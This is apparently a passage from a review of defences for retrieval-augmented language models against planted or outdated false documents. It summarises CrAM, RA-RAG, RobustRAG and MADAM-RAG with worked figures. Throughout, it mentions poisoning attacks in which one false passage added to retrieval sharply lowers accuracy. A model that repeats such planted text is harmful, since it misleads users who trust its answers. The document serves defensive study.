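1. It rescales the credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
2. It multiplies the attention on each document's words by that document's rescaled score, and leaves the attention on the question alone.
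3. It scales the results so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the question, 0.3 to a good document with a score of 10 and 0.5 to a false one with a score of 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0 after step 2, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0 after step 3.

CrAM does this only in some heads. Deng and colleagues chose them by measuring, on 100 questions with a planted false document, how much changing each head lowered the probability of the false answer. Changing every head in Llama 3 lowered its accuracy on the TriviaQA questions from 64.4% to 51.5%.

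The main test gave three small models four passages from Wikipedia and one false passage by GPT-3.5. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters:

| Passages and defence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four good | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Four good and one false, no defence | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Same five, scores written in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
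| Same five, low-scoring passages removed | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| Same five, CrAM | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| Same five, CrAM with perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

GPT-3.5 assigned the credibility scores for the first three defences. CrAM recovered most of the lost accuracy with these scores, but it beat simply removing low-scoring passages by only 4 or 5 points here, and by less than 3 points with the other two models.

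When CrAM was given perfect credibility scores, Llama 3 did better on Natural Questions with a false passage than without one. Deng and colleagues think this is because the false passages often named the right answer in order to deny it, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein". A real misprint wouldn't reveal the right answer this way, so the results probably overstate CrAM's benefit a little.

The researchers didn't test CrAM on good passages alone, and step 1 suggests it could do harm there. The lowest-scoring document always gets a weight of 0 in the chosen heads, even if it scores 9 and the others score 10. If only that document contains the answer, the model may give a wrong answer from memory, which would be both unfaithful and false. CrAM also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't apply it.

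### Estimating reliability from agreement

The credibility scores have to come from somewhere. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, calculate them from how often sources agree. Their system, RA-RAG, treats each website or account as a separate source and answers a set of test questions from each source alone. It then repeats two steps:

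1. It takes a weighted vote on each question. All sources start with the same weight.
2. It calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winning answers, and gives the source a new weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.

In one of their examples, six sources are queried for the start date of season 8 of the television series *Shameless*. Two give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three have nothing relevant. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. But the two sources that give 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their combined weight is (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 1.48. The source that gives 2017 has a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

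Before the vote, RA-RAG also replaces any answer with "I don't know" if the source's own documents don't support it. This step targets answers that are both unfaithful and false, while the weights target answers that faithfully repeat a wrong source.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources of varying reliability, where it was more accurate than ordinary RAG and a simple majority vote. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini answered 78.0% of questions correctly when it consulted all of them, and 76.8% when it used only the four most reliable sources with relevant information, which cut the text it processed by 99%. The main tests always included unreliable sources, so they don't show whether the method reduces accuracy when all the sources are reliable.

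Hwang and colleagues also tried the reliability estimates on real claims, using Google News for comparison. For two politicians whose claims PolitiFact had checked, the estimates were 17.5% (the true share was 16.5%) and 53.9% (the true share was 60.6%). News about politicians is easy to cross-check, but they note that specialised topics have fewer sources to compare, and that a reliable account can suddenly publish falsehoods if someone hacks it.

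### Why copies spoil a vote

Methods that count agreement work best when sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. If the three sources are copies of one page, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Two copies and one independent source do no better, because the copies always outvote the third source.

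Copies also make errors look more certain. If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so when they agree, their answer is right at least 98% of the time. Three copies of one such source always agree, but their answer is still wrong 20% of the time.

RA-RAG's estimates have the same weakness. If most sources copied the misprinted leaflet, "8" would win the first vote. The copies would then get high reliability scores, and a source with the correct dose would get a low one.

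Voting can make answers worse. If each of three independent sources is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Sources could easily be this unreliable just after official guidance changes, when ten pages still give the old advice and one new page gives the correction. A vote would pick the old advice, so the pipeline has to remove outdated documents before voting.

### Answering from each document separately

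In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. One version then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards those found in only a few. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

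Suppose ten passages each produce an answer about the world's highest mountain, and one of them is false and produces "Fuji". With the settings in the paper, a keyword must appear in at least two of the ten answers, so the pipeline keeps "Everest" and drops "Fuji". If only five passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, and the pipeline keeps "Fuji" too.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages from Google Search. With a small Mistral model, one planted false passage reduced the accuracy of ordinary RAG from 69% to 16%. RobustRAG's accuracy was 72% with the false passage and 71% without it. They also proved that for 38% of the questions, RobustRAG would answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage.

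RobustRAG's performance on clean data depends on the version and the task. A second version, which combines the model's word probabilities instead of keywords, lowered accuracy on the clean news questions from 69% to 62%. For short biographies, the keyword version lowered the quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The proof covers no questions when half of the passages are false. RobustRAG also isn't designed for questions that need facts from several passages, such as which supplier had both a valid certificate and a perfect delivery record. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting these into simpler questions first.

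### Letting agents argue over the documents

Documents can disagree and all be correct. Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael Jordan the professor was born in 1956. A majority vote would discard one of those years. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset for testing whether a system can keep both years and still reject a false one, such as 1998. It has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. For each question, up to two documents contain a false answer, and up to two more are irrelevant or low in quality.

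MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate agent. Another model, the aggregator, summarises the agents' answers and explains which ones it accepts. The agents read the summary and can change their answers, for up to three rounds.

The table compares a model's results when it reads all the documents at once with its results when used in MADAM-RAG. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. The FaithEval questions come from the part of that benchmark in which documents disagree, but here the model had to give the right answer instead of replying "conflict". AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no planted falsehoods.

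| Model | FaithEval | RAMDocs | AmbigDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 32.6% → 34.4% | 54.2% → 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% | 41.2% → 52.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 25.0% → 28.0% | 51.5% → 63.0% |

MADAM-RAG improved results on AmbigDocs even without false documents, though those questions suit a system that keeps answers separate. Its gains on RAMDocs were small, and it still failed on about two thirds or more of the questions there. Its accuracy also fell as Wang and colleagues added more false documents, although it stayed ahead of the other methods.

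Debate may matter less than how the system combines the answers. With Llama on FaithEval, the aggregator added 19 percentage points and extra rounds of debate added 5.3. This fits the earlier finding by Becker and colleagues that debate was no better than voting without discussion when one of three agents had a false passage.

### Checking the finished answer

After the model writes an answer, a second program can check each claim and remove the ones that fail. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, a perfect check against the retrieved documents would remove the claims that are both unfaithful and false, but leave all 30 that faithfully repeat a source's error, which are 3.2% of the remaining 930 claims. It would also remove a correct "4" if the leaflet had the misprint.

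A check against independent evidence can catch both failures, even if it makes some mistakes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 claims are false. A check that finds 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would remove 54 false claims and 47 true ones, leaving 899 claims, of which 6 (0.7%) are false. This works only if the evidence is independent, which it was not for the reviewing agent in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

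### What it costs not to answer

When a check fails, the system can decline to answer. This prevents some false answers but also withholds some right ones. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 documents were wrong, and a sceptical model rejected 12 of those along with about 29 of the right ones. If the system declines to answer in all 41 cases, the accuracy of its remaining answers rises from 98% to 99.2%. Reporting only that increase would leave out the 4.1% of questions that got no answer.

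In this example, declining is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good (29 / 12). That is probably true of drug doses but not of restaurant opening hours. If 200 of the 1,000 documents were wrong, the same model would reject 120 wrong ones and 24 right ones, and the threshold would fall from 2.4 to 0.2.

Most of these studies don't directly measure this drawback. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked how MADAM-RAG's answers changed over three rounds on RAMDocs. The share of its answers that were right rose from 67.4% to 68.6%, but it included a slightly smaller share of all the right answers. They argue that leaving out a right answer does less harm than including a false one. But a missing drug warning can also be dangerous.

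### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose a patient reports that the system gave a maximum dose of 8 tablets, but the regulator's current record gives 4. To find the cause, the team needs a record of what each stage produced, including the documents in the collection at the time, the retrieved passages, the full prompt, the model's draft and the final answer. It can then find the first stage where the correct dose is missing.

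| Where the correct dose disappears | What probably failed |
|---|---|
| It isn't in the collection | Document maintenance |
| It's in the collection but not in the retrieved passages | The retriever |
| It's in the retrieved passages but not in the prompt | A filter or credibility score |
| It's in the prompt but not in the draft | The model, or the way it combines documents |
| It's in the draft but not in the final answer | The check after generation |

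The team also has to check whether the "8" was in the prompt. If it was, the answer repeats a source's error. If it wasn't, the answer is both unfaithful and false. When the prompt contains both the correct dose and the "8", the answer is faithful to one document and contradicts another, so the team should find out why the model used the wrong one.

To confirm the cause, the team can insert the correct text at the stage that seems to have failed and run the rest of the pipeline several times. If the answer is now reliably "4", that stage was the problem. If the answer is still "8", a later stage has a fault as well. For example, adding the correct leaflet to the collection won't help if the retriever keeps returning the old one.

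Tay traced missing retraction warnings in much the same way, without access to the tools' internals. The tool Undermind warned about one retracted paper but not another. Its reference lists showed the word "RETRACTED" in the title of only the first paper, so the model could use the label when it had one, and the fault was in the data about the second paper. The search index behind scite's assistant correctly marked a paper as retracted, but the assistant summarised the paper without a warning, so the label must have been lost or ignored somewhere between the index and the answer.
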